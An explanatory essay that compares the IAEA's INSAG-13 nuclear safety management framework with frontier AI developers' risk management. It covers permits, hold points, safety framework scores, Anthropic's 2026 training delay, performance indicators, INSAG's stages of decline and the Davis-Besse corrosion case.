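# INSAG-13: Nuclear Safety Management Systems as a Model for Frontier AI Developers

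## What INSAG-13 is and how it relates to AI safety

INSAG-13, *Management of Operational Safety in Nuclear Power Plants*, is a report on how a company that runs nuclear power plants should organise itself to run them safely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, published it in October 1999. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts who advise the head of the agency, wrote it. The report is about management and contains hardly any reactor engineering. It covers how a company sets its safety policy, plans and controls work, trains and supervises people, and notices early when its safety is slipping.

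INSAG-13's connection to artificial intelligence is indirect. Like nuclear operators, companies that train the most capable AI models have to manage a potentially dangerous technology under commercial pressure, and some AI governance researchers look to nuclear power for ways to do it.

### The status of an INSAG report

The IAEA's Director General set up INSAG in 1985. For some years from the early 2000s, the group dropped "Advisory" from its name and addressed industry and the public directly (IAEA Bulletin, *The New INSAG*, 2004), but it has since gone back to advising the Director General. Its members come from regulators, industry and research. Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference* (2022), they do not represent their governments or employers. Part of their job is to recommend principles on which to base safety standards.

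The IAEA's Board of Governors must approve the agency's safety requirements, whereas an INSAG report is issued on the Director General's authority as the view of a group of experts. Nobody is obliged to follow INSAG-13. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, wrote in its foreword that each state is fully responsible for the safety of its own nuclear facilities, and that receiving advice does not reduce that responsibility.

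INSAG wrote INSAG-13 mainly for managers and others who organise safety-related work at nuclear plants, but expected it to interest regulators too. INSAG deliberately left out detailed arrangements because they depend on a country's law and on the company's culture, which it describes as "the way we do things round here".

### From Chernobyl to INSAG-13

The term "safety culture" dates from INSAG's first report, its 1986 summary of the meeting that reviewed the Chernobyl accident. In 1988, the group described it as a basic principle of management. The industry used the term more and more, but nobody had settled what it meant or how to tell whether a plant had a good safety culture. INSAG tried to answer both questions in its fourth report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991).

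The group defined safety culture there as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, as an overriding priority, safety issues at a nuclear plant get "the attention warranted by their significance". Because the definition covers organisations as well as individuals, INSAG divided safety culture into a framework, which managers must provide, and the attitude of staff at all levels in responding to it. It also held that good practices are not enough if people follow them mechanically. INSAG expected everyone in the industry to reply that they already did all this, so it added observable signs of a good safety culture and a long list of questions for self-examination.

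INSAG-13 takes up this framework and treats a company's arrangements for safety, which it calls the safety management system, as the structural side of safety culture. It gives individual attitudes about half a page and refers back to the 1991 report. The brief treatment reflects how the subject was divided, not a judgement that attitudes matter less. In the foreword to the IAEA's *INSAG-15* (2002), a later report on safety culture, ElBaradei called formal management systems essential and the commitment of the workforce equally important.

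According to INSAG, a company with a strong safety culture will have an effective safety management system, and the system in turn shapes people's working environment and so their attitudes. This is plausible, but it makes the system's effect hard to isolate, because a well-run plant will tend to have both a strong culture and an effective system. INSAG's evidence consists of the results of audits and reviews, and an annex of events at plants that it attributes to weak safety management. Such evidence can show that poor management contributed to incidents, but not how many incidents a good system prevents.

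### What a safety management system is

INSAG defines the safety management system as the arrangements an organisation makes for managing safety "in order to promote a strong safety culture and achieve good safety performance". The organisation here is the operating organisation, the company or utility that runs the plant and has primary responsibility for its safety.

The system has two general aims, which follow the two halves of that definition. The first is to improve safety performance by planning, controlling and supervising safety-related activities during normal operation, emergencies, and transitions between plant states. The second is to build good attitudes and behaviour in individuals and teams so that they can work safely.

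INSAG-13 warns against treating "safety management system" as the name of a department or as an optional extra. Some parts of the system exist mainly for safety, such as nuclear safety committees and the procedure for authorising changes to the plant. Others serve the rest of the business just as much. For example, a company needs competent staff both to make electricity and to make it safely. The system also includes dealings with suppliers and contractors, and some things that nobody writes down, such as a supervisor's habit of praising careful work.

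For these reasons INSAG regards the safety management system as part of the company's quality management system, the wider set of arrangements a company uses to make sure its work meets the required standard. But having a quality system does not guarantee an effective safety management system, because someone still has to identify which arrangements safety requires and put them in place. An auditor who checks work against written procedures will find people who ignored a procedure, but may well miss that a necessary procedure was never written. Similarly, an AI developer could have excellent code review and release checks but no step for checking whether a new model could help a user make a weapon.

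### The four-part loop

INSAG shows the system in two diagrams. The system has four elements within the operating organisation, which are surrounded by the law, the regulator, and other outside bodies such as plant vendors and research institutes.

Senior managers carry out the element that the group calls "definition of safety requirements and organization." They write a safety policy, set standards and targets, provide money and people, and decide who is responsible for what. Legal and regulatory requirements enter the system here. The managers tell planners what needs to be done, to what standard, and by whom.

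Under "planning, control and support", planners turn those expectations into arrangements for particular jobs. They assess each job's risks and write precautions into its instructions. The jobs that most affect safety get the tightest controls, such as permits and hold points (stages at which work must stop until someone completes a check). This element also covers training, communication and supervision. Workers should have the instructions, permission and skills they need before they start a job.

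"Implementation" is the work itself. Here INSAG lists only three expectations of individuals, repeated from the 1991 report: a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. The work produces results, faults, and reports of near misses, which are events that did no significant harm but whose causes could have led to harm.

The operating organisation uses all this for "audit, review and feedback". It measures its performance, has both insiders and outsiders examine it, and corrects what they find. It does this to confirm that it carried out its plans and applied its standards, and to learn from its own experience and that of other companies. What it learns goes back to managers and planners as corrective actions, revised targets and priorities for improvement. INSAG adds that someone should check whether a completed corrective action dealt with the original problem,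 a step that a busy company could easily skip.

In a hypothetical case, a plant replaces a cooling pump with a newer model. The company's standard on modifications requires engineers to assess the change beforehand, and they confirm that the new pump fits and delivers enough water. During installation, a technician notices that the pump draws more current than the circuit was built for, stops, and reports it. The engineers upgrade the circuit, which fixes the problem for this pump only. A reviewer then asks why the assessment missed the problem and finds that the standard has no question about electrical load, so managers add one. Engineers assessing the next modification, perhaps to a valve or a fan, will then check electrical load too.

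INSAG uses "self-regulation" to mean that an operating organisation continually finds and corrects its own failings while a regulator checks that it does. The term can mislead readers from other industries, where it often means that there is no regulator.

### Later requirements, and aviation

The IAEA has since covered the same ground in formal requirements, which countries can make legally binding through their own rules. In 2006 it issued GS-R-3, on management systems for nuclear facilities and activities. The IAEA's *GSR Part 2 Leadership and Management for Safety*, which the Board adopted on 7 June 2016, replaced GS-R-3. The IAEA's *Top Management Must Lead for Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2016) highlighted the new document's greater emphasis on senior managers. GSR Part 2 still appears to be current, since a trade website carried a new IAEA guide on how to meet it in May 2026 (Certifico's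 *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety*, 2026).

SSR-2/2 (Rev. 1), also from 2016, applies specifically to power plants, and the agency is revising it as DS532. The draft, the IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, would require an operating organisation to "establish, implement, assess and continually improve an integrated management system", which is close to INSAG's loop. The organisation would also have to put safety ahead of production and project schedules. Member states had until 5 December 2025 to comment, according to the IAEA's *Explanatory Note*. The 2016 version stands until the agency's Commission on Safety Standards endorses the new text and the Board approves it. The draft's "integrated" system would cover everything, whereas INSAG had to warn its readers against managing safety separately from the rest of the business.

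Civil aviation also has safety management systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, organizes them under policy and objectives, risk management, assurance, and promotion. This scheme clearly resembles INSAG's, although it lists risk management separately, while INSAG includes it in planning.

### Frontier AI developers and the nuclear analogy

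Frontier AI developers like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published a frontier safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Typically, the developer names dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them, and describes the safeguards it will apply if a model has them.

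Such a framework covers some of the policy-making and some of the risk assessment in INSAG's loop, so it is narrower than a safety management system. The developer may have good arrangements for training, supervision or audit that it describes elsewhere or not at all. INSAG thought that many nuclear companies, similarly, already had the components of a system but had not recognised them as one. It advised them to sort their existing processes under the headings of the loop and look for gaps and duplicates. One can review an AI developer's arrangements in much the same way.

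AI researchers have shown more interest in nuclear weapons than in nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Most of them concern early attempts to control nuclear technology, deterrence between rival powers, arms treaties, or the case for an "IAEA for AI". Only a few, all from 2024 and 2025, deal with domestic safety regulation. These use the nuclear power industry as a model, usually alongside other industries such as aviation, medicines and finance.

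According to Hatz, the central lesson these few draw is that developers should prevent harm in advance, through sound internal risk management and a strong safety culture, and should decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, for example, propose that developers demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below set thresholds, a principle they take from nuclear regulation. Other researchers propose a single oversight body with deep technical expertise, incident reporting modelled on nuclear power and aviation, or liability rules like those for nuclear operators. These proposals are close to INSAG's subject matter, but they draw on nuclear safety practice in general. No published work on AI appears to cite INSAG-13 itself, and Hatz does not mention INSAG in her discussion.

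The usual objections to nuclear models for AI are aimed at proposals that borrow from weapons control. They have little force against INSAG-13, which comes from nuclear power and is about what a company does on its own premises, with technology that it can inspect whenever it likes. Critics of international control through an "IAEA for AI" argue that fast-changing software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that countries do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on those of the bomb after Hiroshima.

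Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even where the two fields differ, because it supplies concepts, warns of past failures and widens the range of policies that people will consider. However, this argument gives less support for directly transferring a working arrangement from one field to the other, which she acknowledges would require the fields to be closely similar.

AI developers know less about their product than nuclear operators do, which weakens the comparison. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write that nuclear power and aviation became dramatically safer by making risk management a fixed part of the industry, and they want the same for AI. They say risk modelling explains only part of those gains, and they do not try to separate out the effect of management systems like INSAG's. They also stress that AI developers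 train a model instead of designing it piece by piece, so nobody has a complete blueprint of its internal logic. A nuclear operating organisation plans its work around a safety case, the documents that justify the plant's design and how the company means to run it. An AI developer has much less to plan from. The problem already shows in risk assessment, where Touzet and colleagues found that published estimates mostly measure what a model can do, without estimating how likely or severe harm would be.

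## From safety policy to control of daily work

A nuclear company's safety policy has no effect until it reaches the people who open valves and handle fuel. The IAEA's INSAG-13 says all staff should be able to recognise an "unbroken chain" of requirements and responsibilities from the boardroom to the workplace.

### The chain of requirements

The chain is partly a hierarchy of documents. The corporate safety policy is at the top, followed by a statement of the processes and responsibilities that will achieve the policy's goals, then standards that set out what managers expect of each process, and finally the instructions and procedures that people use every day. INSAG advised companies to involve staff in writing and reviewing these documents, so that people would see why the rules affecting their work exist.

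Suppose the equipment for shutting down the reactor must always work. The board adopts a policy that gives safety the highest priority, and pays for enough competent staff and the right tools. A standard then requires workers to return every valve to its correct position after maintenance, and a second person to check it. The maintenance manager is responsible for meeting this standard, because INSAG assigns responsibility for safety to the line managers who run each operation. The manager remains responsible when a contractor does the work, and someone at the plant must still understand that work well enough to notice a problem and correct it.

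Before a job starts, planners assess its risks. In this case, a valve left shut could disable part of the shutdown system. The planners decide whether the job is acceptable and which precautions will make the risk as low as reasonably achievable. They write the precautions into the procedure and a permit to work, which authorises a team to do a specified job under stated conditions. The technicians have trained for the task, and some posts require a formal qualification. A supervisor watches the tasks that matter most to safety and corrects poor practice immediately.

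INSAG describes a plant that had the right checks on paper, but where they failed in practice. During a test after a refuelling shutdown, one group of the reactor's emergency shutdown equipment did not work. Staff had missed the valve checks after maintenance, and a second, independent check of all the valves did not reveal the error. An IAEA review team traced the failure to plant managers, who had not planned for anyone to verify how strictly staff did the checks. The team also found that staff seldom saw managers supporting a rigorous approach.

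Failures can also occur much higher in the chain, between the utility and its regulator. One utility sent its regulator a programme of tests for emergency diesel generators in 1992, and the regulator had still not approved it in 1998. Where approvals were missing, the plant used its proposed tests anyway so that operators would at least have clear instructions. In doing so, it lost the benefit of an outside review and broke a procedural requirement.

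Control of daily work sometimes fails because one instruction isn't passed on. At another plant, a worker was given the key to a sump area and warned to look through the door but not go in. The job was postponed to the next shift, which got the key but not the warning. Two workers went in despite a sign on the door and received radiation doses.

### Graded control, permits and hold points

Under INSAG-13, the more a task matters to safety, the tighter the controls on it. Any activity that could significantly affect safety needs a written procedure. Some tasks are reserved for specially authorised people, such as reactor operators. Critical activities, which for INSAG include tests and experiments, need advance authorisation and a permit. Planners can add hold points to complex tasks.

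A useful hold point specifies where work stops, what someone must check, and who may let the work continue. It belongs just before a step that is hard to undo or that would hide a mistake. Before technicians close a large vessel, for instance, an inspector might have to confirm that no tools are left inside. The people under pressure to finish then no longer decide alone whether to go on. But the valve case shows that a check does little good if the checker does not look properly.

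One of INSAG's questions for self-examination is whether a company has a way to make sure that control is neither inadequate nor excessive. INSAG does not explain the danger of excessive control, but one can imagine a manager who has to sign fifty permits a day and soon stops reading them.

### The hot-cell accident

A hot cell is a shielded room for highly radioactive objects, which workers handle from outside. At one plant, a team testing a new hot cell meant to practise on a dummy fuel assembly but took apart a real spent one. Three maintenance workers received radiation doses above the limit.

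INSAG attributes the accident to poor organisation of the work. Planning, authorisation and communication all failed. The permit did not mention the programme of tests that the new equipment needed, or the need to put the dummy in the cell beforehand, and nobody in authority checked that the permit was correct. No copy of the test programme was attached to the permit, and nobody told the team about the programme. Finally, the senior mechanical engineer let his team start without the official handover of the workplace, which included reporting to the works manager. The team began work believing that the apparatus held a dummy.

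The accident happened even though the plant had a handover procedure. The permit should have turned the general rules into instructions for this job, but it left out the one fact on which everyone's safety depended. A hold point requiring someone to identify the assembly before the team touched it would probably have prevented the accident.

An AI developer could make a similar mistake. Suppose a team testing whether a new model can break into computer networks mistakenly connects it to a real network instead of a simulated one. A permit for the test would name the correct network, and a hold point would keep the model switched off until a second engineer had confirmed that it was connected to that network.

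### Changing the organisation

Companies that run hazardous plants assess engineering changes before making them, and give the riskiest changes close, independent scrutiny. INSAG wanted them to treat organisational changes the same way. At the time, electricity companies were cutting costs and staff, changing owners and handing more work to contractors.

Such changes can improve safety. Better maintenance planning, for example, shortens the list of outstanding repairs and so reduces equipment faults. But pressure to refuel quickly can lead to poor inspections and makeshift repairs, and the plant may then have to shut down unexpectedly. Workers may also break safety rules in a misguided attempt to save the company money. INSAG expected managers to make clear that they do not want workers to do this.

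INSAG sets separate tests for the final structure and the transition when a change could significantly affect safety. The final structure must have enough trained people in every area critical to safety, with clear roles. During the transition, the company must keep its existing experts until their replacements have finished training, and everyone must still know who is responsible for what. A significant departure from the transition plan needs a fresh review.

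A change may produce a sound final structure and still be unsafe while it is under way. If a company hands its maintenance to a contractor who will be fully competent by June, but its own experts leave in March, nobody competent will be there for three months. An AI developer that merges its safety testing team into a product division should ask who will do the testing during the move and who will be able to stop a release afterwards.

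INSAG also wanted companies to monitor the effects of a change as it proceeds, have countermeasures ready, and keep the regulator informed. It recommended involving staff in the planning, partly because they may notice problems the planners missed, and partly because people who do not understand or accept a change tend to lose morale.

### A risk management framework for AI developers

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for AI developers that covers the upper part of this chain. It draws on nuclear power, aviation and other industries, but the nuclear documents it cites deal with calculating the probability of accidents and setting safety goals, not with managing daily work.

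Their framework has four components:

- **Risk identification:** The developer reviews known risks, has experts probe the model for unknown ones, and works out step by step how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** It sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it will not exceed, and translates this into measurable thresholds for the model's capabilities and for its safeguards.
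- **Risk treatment:** It puts the safeguards in place, such as security against theft of the model and controls on how people use it, and monitors whether they work.
- **Risk governance:** It decides who makes decisions about risk and who checks them.

The risk tolerance serves much of the same purpose as the safety policy in INSAG's chain, but is more specific. One example from Campos and colleagues is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should ideally set such limits, as aviation regulators do, and that developers should set and document their own in the meantime.

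Each risk has an owner, a senior manager responsible for managing it. A risk register, which all employees can consult, records the owner, the level of risk before and after safeguards, the state of the safeguards, and a plan of action with deadlines and resources. INSAG's line manager is responsible for a set of operations, whereas a risk owner is responsible for one kind of harm wherever in the company it arises. Assigning responsibility by risk suits AI because a single model can create several different risks. However, the owner of the cyberattack risk may have no authority over the team whose training run increases it. INSAG's advice to make managers' responsibilities compatible, and to give people the resources to meet them, would apply here.

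Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, the long computation that produces the finished model. Some safeguards, especially security, take a long time to build, and early work is under less pressure from a release date. Developers can use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the computing power used to train it, to forecast which thresholds the new model will cross. During training, they must measure the model's capabilities and look for surprises. If the safeguards fall short of the required level, development must stop until they reach it.

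That last rule is effectively a hold point, but it applies to a whole model. Campos and colleagues want senior managers to have clear rules for go/no-go decisions, and describe nothing like the permit that authorises one team to do one job. A developer that adopted their full framework would still have to work out the lower half of the chain from safety policy to daily work.

### What developers have committed to

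Campos and colleagues found that developers' published safety policies rarely built on or even referred to established risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) turned the proposal into 65 weighted criteria and scored the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%.

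| Component | Median | Highest company score | Score for copying the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis and evaluation the weakest area, although risk identification has a slightly lower median score. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none committed to a process for finding entirely new kinds of risk. In governance, the best practices are much better than the typical ones, which suggests that many companies could improve by copying their competitors.

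Commitments to stop work were also weak. No company scored above 50% for a policy of halting development when safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI committed to halting further development at its critical thresholds, but xAI said only that it "may temporarily" shut down a system. Many frameworks leave it unclear who has the final say and use phrases like "may consider" for their most important actions, so a hold point written in those terms would not require anyone to stop work.

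Stelling and colleagues based these scores on documents and could not see what the companies did in private. They gave credit for the presence of a commitment, not its quality, and several of them had helped write the framework they used as the benchmark. A nuclear company's policy would also look thin to someone who had never seen the procedures beneath it. The low scores therefore show that outsiders can trace only the first steps from safety policy to daily work, not that developers control that work badly.

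At least one developer did not follow its own commitment when releasing a model. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, after promising in its framework to share such results. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that were in a draft of the framework, and Grok 4 exceeds the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills. Other companies have also weakened commitments without a clear justification. A developer that followed INSAG's advice on organisational change would assess how such a revision would affect safety before adopting it. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored.

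### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026, Anthropic tried two measures that look rather like hold points. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on slowing AI development, and presented the company's actions as first steps towards following the legislation he was proposing.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company wanted time to strengthen its security and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

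Like a hold point, the delay comes before a major step and depends on a condition. But the condition is that Anthropic itself is satisfied, which is much looser than a specified check by a specified person. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much work the company held back. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. This doubt would be easier to settle if the company had put a hold point in a published plan months earlier.

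The other measure is a waiting period. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company is adopting the wait as an experiment. The wait is a form of graded control because it applies only to the most advanced models and to one especially risky use. But unlike a hold point, which lasts until someone has completed the check, it ends after 14 days regardless of what has been found about the model.

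Amodei's own comparison is with a different part of a nuclear plant. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote him as calling the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods slow the reaction in a reactor's core by absorbing neutrons, so the image fits a measure meant mainly to slow things down. His legislative proposals come closer to a hold point. They include a wait of 60 to 90 days that a government agency could lengthen, and a power to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

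Forecasters expect both of Anthropic's measures to have small effects on the pace of AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so much of the progress does too. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the same group's model, so their figure doesn't independently confirm the group's estimates.

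Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims can be true, since Anthropic may lose much of its lead to the delay while the arrival of dangerous AI barely changes. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, which is a fair criticism if the aim is to slow the whole field. A hold point has a more modest purpose and can be judged by what happens during the stop. If Anthropic makes its models much harder to steal by January, the delay will have been useful even if it changed no forecast.

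### Procedures for work that nobody fully understands

A reasonable objection is that procedures suit well-understood hazards, and the hazards of AI research are not well understood. A plant operator knows what a closed valve does, but an AI researcher often trains a model partly to find out what it can do. Stelling and colleagues make the related point that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, while AI developers must prepare for capabilities that do not exist yet and for harms that may be irreversible. A detailed procedure for such work could easily be wrong and could make people overconfident.

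INSAG's approach partly covers work with unknown results. Advance authorisation for an experiment settles who may start, under what conditions, and with what precautions, even if no one knows what the result will be. INSAG also wanted arrangements for situations outside the procedures, such as abnormal findings from inspections and special tests, so that someone stays in control while people consider what the finding means.

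In one case described in INSAG-13, a maintenance worker noticed during a refuelling shutdown that a large valve was not fully closed. He tried to close it, could not, and turned it the wrong way by mistake. More than 16 cubic metres of water ran out of the refuelling pool. INSAG concludes that he should have questioned whether his action was safe when the situation was unclear. Similarly, AI researchers could agree before an experiment which results would make them stop and whom they would tell.

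But graded control requires knowing roughly how dangerous a task is before it begins. For a new AI model, developers estimate this from forecasts and tests of earlier models. If these are wrong, a dangerous experiment may get the light controls meant for a routine one. INSAG's approach therefore handles surprises in familiar work better than unfamiliar hazards. A developer can partly compensate by starting with strict controls and relaxing them as it learns more about the model.

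### Whether a company can install a safety culture

Another objection is that a company can copy a nuclear operator's permits and registers in a month, but not its safety culture, meaning the habits that make people take those documents seriously. The hot-cell and valve accidents above support this, since staff had procedures and did not follow them.

INSAG would largely agree. It wrote that a safety management system is "vitally dependent" on how individuals respond to it. It prescribed no organisational structure and thought a company's existing culture would largely determine which rewards and sanctions work. A developer with a few hundred researchers therefore has no reason to copy a utility's structure.

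INSAG nevertheless thought managers could influence culture through ordinary, visible acts, such as spending time where the work happens, responding promptly to reported concerns, and applying rewards and sanctions fairly. Campos and colleagues similarly want leaders to set the tone and employees to be able to speak up without fear. They warn that if managers at each level prefer to pass on good news, senior managers will underestimate the risks. Neither group shows how often such efforts succeed or how long they take. A developer that introduces permits should therefore put as much effort into supervising their use as into designing them, and watch especially closely what people do when a permit could delay a launch.

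## Measuring safety performance and recognising decline

Supervisors can see whether people follow procedures on the jobs they watch, but senior managers also need to know whether safety across the plant is getting better or worse. INSAG wanted operating organisations to measure safety performance wherever they could do so meaningfully. Other staff may collect the figures, but line managers have to study them and decide what to do.

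### Why no single number is enough

INSAG reported general agreement that no single indicator measures nuclear safety. Severe accidents are too rare to be a useful measure, since even a badly run plant may go decades without one. Managers therefore have to count less serious events, each of which reflects only part of the plant's safety. A low number of unplanned shutdowns, for example, is weak evidence that the emergency pumps would start.

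When INSAG-13 was written, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an industry body, used ten main performance indicators. Four concerned electricity production: how much the plant was able to supply, how much it lost to unplanned causes, how efficiently it turned heat into power, and how often the reactor had an unplanned rapid shutdown (scram). The other six were safety system performance, fuel reliability, water chemistry, workers' total radiation dose, the volume of low-level solid waste, and the industrial accident rate.

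Some of these measure safety only indirectly, and some matter more for certain reactor designs, but INSAG found them useful together. Plants with a poor record on most of them typically have operational problems that could affect safety, and a decline in a few at once is an early warning that managers should investigate.

### Lagging and leading indicators

WANO's ten indicators are lagging indicators, which measure past results. The scram rate shows how the plant ran last year, and it helps predict next year's performance only if the trend continues. Leading indicators, such as the number of inspections or the share of training completed on time, measure current efforts to improve safety. INSAG considered leading indicators particularly valuable but harder to develop and to measure objectively. For example, a manager can double the number of inspections by making each one half as thorough.

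When reports of near misses increase, staff may be making more mistakes, or they may be reporting a larger share of them. Managers can check which explanation is right using measures that don't depend on staff's willingness to report, such as the number of scrams. INSAG encouraged a rising trend in reports because near misses have similar causes to serious events, which gives the plant a chance to correct those causes before a serious event occurs. If managers reward staff for a low number of reports, they will probably get fewer reports and learn less.

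INSAG also suggested detailed indicators for individual departments. A maintenance manager might track the repair backlog, how much work technicians have to redo, how many control room instruments are out of service, and how often people use workarounds instead of the written procedure. Repeat events deserve special attention because they show that an earlier correction failed. At one plant, an oil cooler on an emergency diesel generator leaked. A neighbouring power station had already had the same problem and had shared its finding that only a stainless steel cooler would solve it. The plant still installed tubes of the original material, which soon failed too.

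### How the figures can mislead

INSAG warned that chance can hide a trend when the numbers are small. Suppose, for example, that a plant averages one unplanned shutdown a year, its safety never changes, and shutdowns occur independently of each other. The number in a given year then follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly *k* shutdowns is e⁻¹/*k*!. The plant will have no shutdowns in 37% of years and three or more in 8%. Among ten such plants, the chance that at least one has three or more in a given year is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. A company that owned all ten and investigated the worst one each year would often be investigating shutdowns that were high only by chance.

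Averaging over a longer period smooths out chance variation, but changes take longer to show. In another illustration, a plant has had 4 minor events a month for a year, and an improvement cuts this to 2. After three months, the 12-month rolling average is (9 × 4 + 3 × 2)/12 = 3.5, which reflects only a quarter of the improvement. The same delay applies when safety gets worse. If events rise from 2 a month to 4, the average after three months is only 2.5.

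### The five stages of decline

INSAG thought that early signs of decline are usually ambiguous, and that by the time they are clear, it is often too late to avoid serious problems. It described a typical decline in five stages.

| Stage | What happens at the plant | How people respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Over-confidence | Results are good and outside reviewers praise the plant | They become more satisfied with themselves than they should be |
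| 2. Complacency | Minor events begin | They do too few self-assessments to understand the events; oversight groups weaken; managers delay or cancel some improvements |
| 3. Denial | Minor events multiply and more significant ones begin | They treat the events as isolated cases and reject critical findings; they correct problems unsystematically and end improvement programmes early |
| 4. Danger | A few potentially severe events occur | They dismiss criticism from auditors and regulators as biased; oversight groups often keep quiet out of fear |
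| 5. Collapse | The problems are obvious to everyone | The regulator carries out special evaluations; the company usually has to replace its managers and pay for a major improvement programme |

INSAG wanted companies to recognise decline after the first two stages, or early in stage 3 at the latest. Judging by the table, the likely reason is that the first real evidence, cancelled improvements and unexplained minor events, appears at stage 2, and people begin to reject bad news during stage 3. At stage 1, the plant's results look just like those of a plant that deserves its praise. By stage 4, the people whose job is to deliver bad news may have stopped trying.

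The five stages come from experience of plants that got into trouble, not from a controlled study, so they don't show how many plants reach stage 2 and recover unaided, or how often a plant skips a stage. *When operators and regulators fall into a confidence trap* simulates a possible mechanism for the early stages. In the simulation, a fall in common failures makes the risk seem smaller. The regulator comes to trust the operator more and accepts weaker protection against disaster, while the operator gradually trades safety for productivity. The simulation shows how success could lead to decline, but each of these links is an assumption, and INSAG's stages are not part of the model.

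### Self-assessment and how it fails

INSAG's main remedy is self-assessment, in which staff at all levels routinely and critically review their own work, supported by periodic outside reviews. INSAG warned that if a company relies on outsiders or events to expose a weakness, the repairs are often far more extensive and expensive.

To help plants recognise decline, INSAG listed 14 conditions that it had often found at plants with significant problems. They include poor housekeeping, a rising rate of human error, little use of lessons from past events, and top managers who hear only good news. Another is a failure to recognise declining performance, which a plant will struggle to detect in itself. Even the best plants have a few of these conditions, but more than a few suggest a serious decline.

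INSAG lists several ways self-assessment can fail. It can miss the real cause of a problem. After staff find a problem, managers may seem uncommitted to solving it, set no priorities, provide too little money, fail to gain staff support, or lose interest before anything has measurably improved. Some plants had excellent computer systems for analysing events but corrected only the immediate fault, not the broader weakness.

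INSAG's annex describes two reviews from 1997 that found failures in self-assessment and in many other areas. The first, of a utility and its plants, found problems with structure and policies at the top of the organisation, weak planning and control of work at the plants, and an unsatisfactory audit and feedback process. In the second case, a national regulator had told a plant that its performance was declining. A year later, the regulator's inspectors found that the plant's self-assessments, corrective actions and root cause analyses were generally ineffective. They thought the plant had avoided worse problems mainly because it was fairly new and robustly designed, and the decline had been short.

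Both cases fit INSAG's account of decline, and the second shows that a regulator can see a problem a plant has not dealt with. But INSAG chose them as examples of poor management, so they cannot show how reliably its warning signs predict trouble.

### What the indicators showed at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is a harder test, because its ratings were good while its reactor was corroding. In March 2002 its owner, FirstEnergy, found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel head, the steel cap on top of the reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin lining, not meant to hold the pressure, kept the water in. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

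Throughout those years, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered FirstEnergy a good performer. In April 2000 the NRC introduced colour-coded ratings, and Davis-Besse received only green, the best rating, until the discovery. One indicator measured leakage from the reactor's cooling system. The limit for leaks of unknown origin was 1 gallon a minute, and anything up to half of that counted as green, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002). GAO found that the plant had leaked about 0.06 gallons a minute or less until mid-1998. The rate then rose as high as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, the rate stayed between 0.15 and 0.25, which was well within the green range but at least two and a half times the old level.

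More mundane measures gave a much stronger signal. Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the reactor building before 1998, but they cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. FirstEnergy made this cleaning a routine task. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but they clogged hundreds of times and contained rust.

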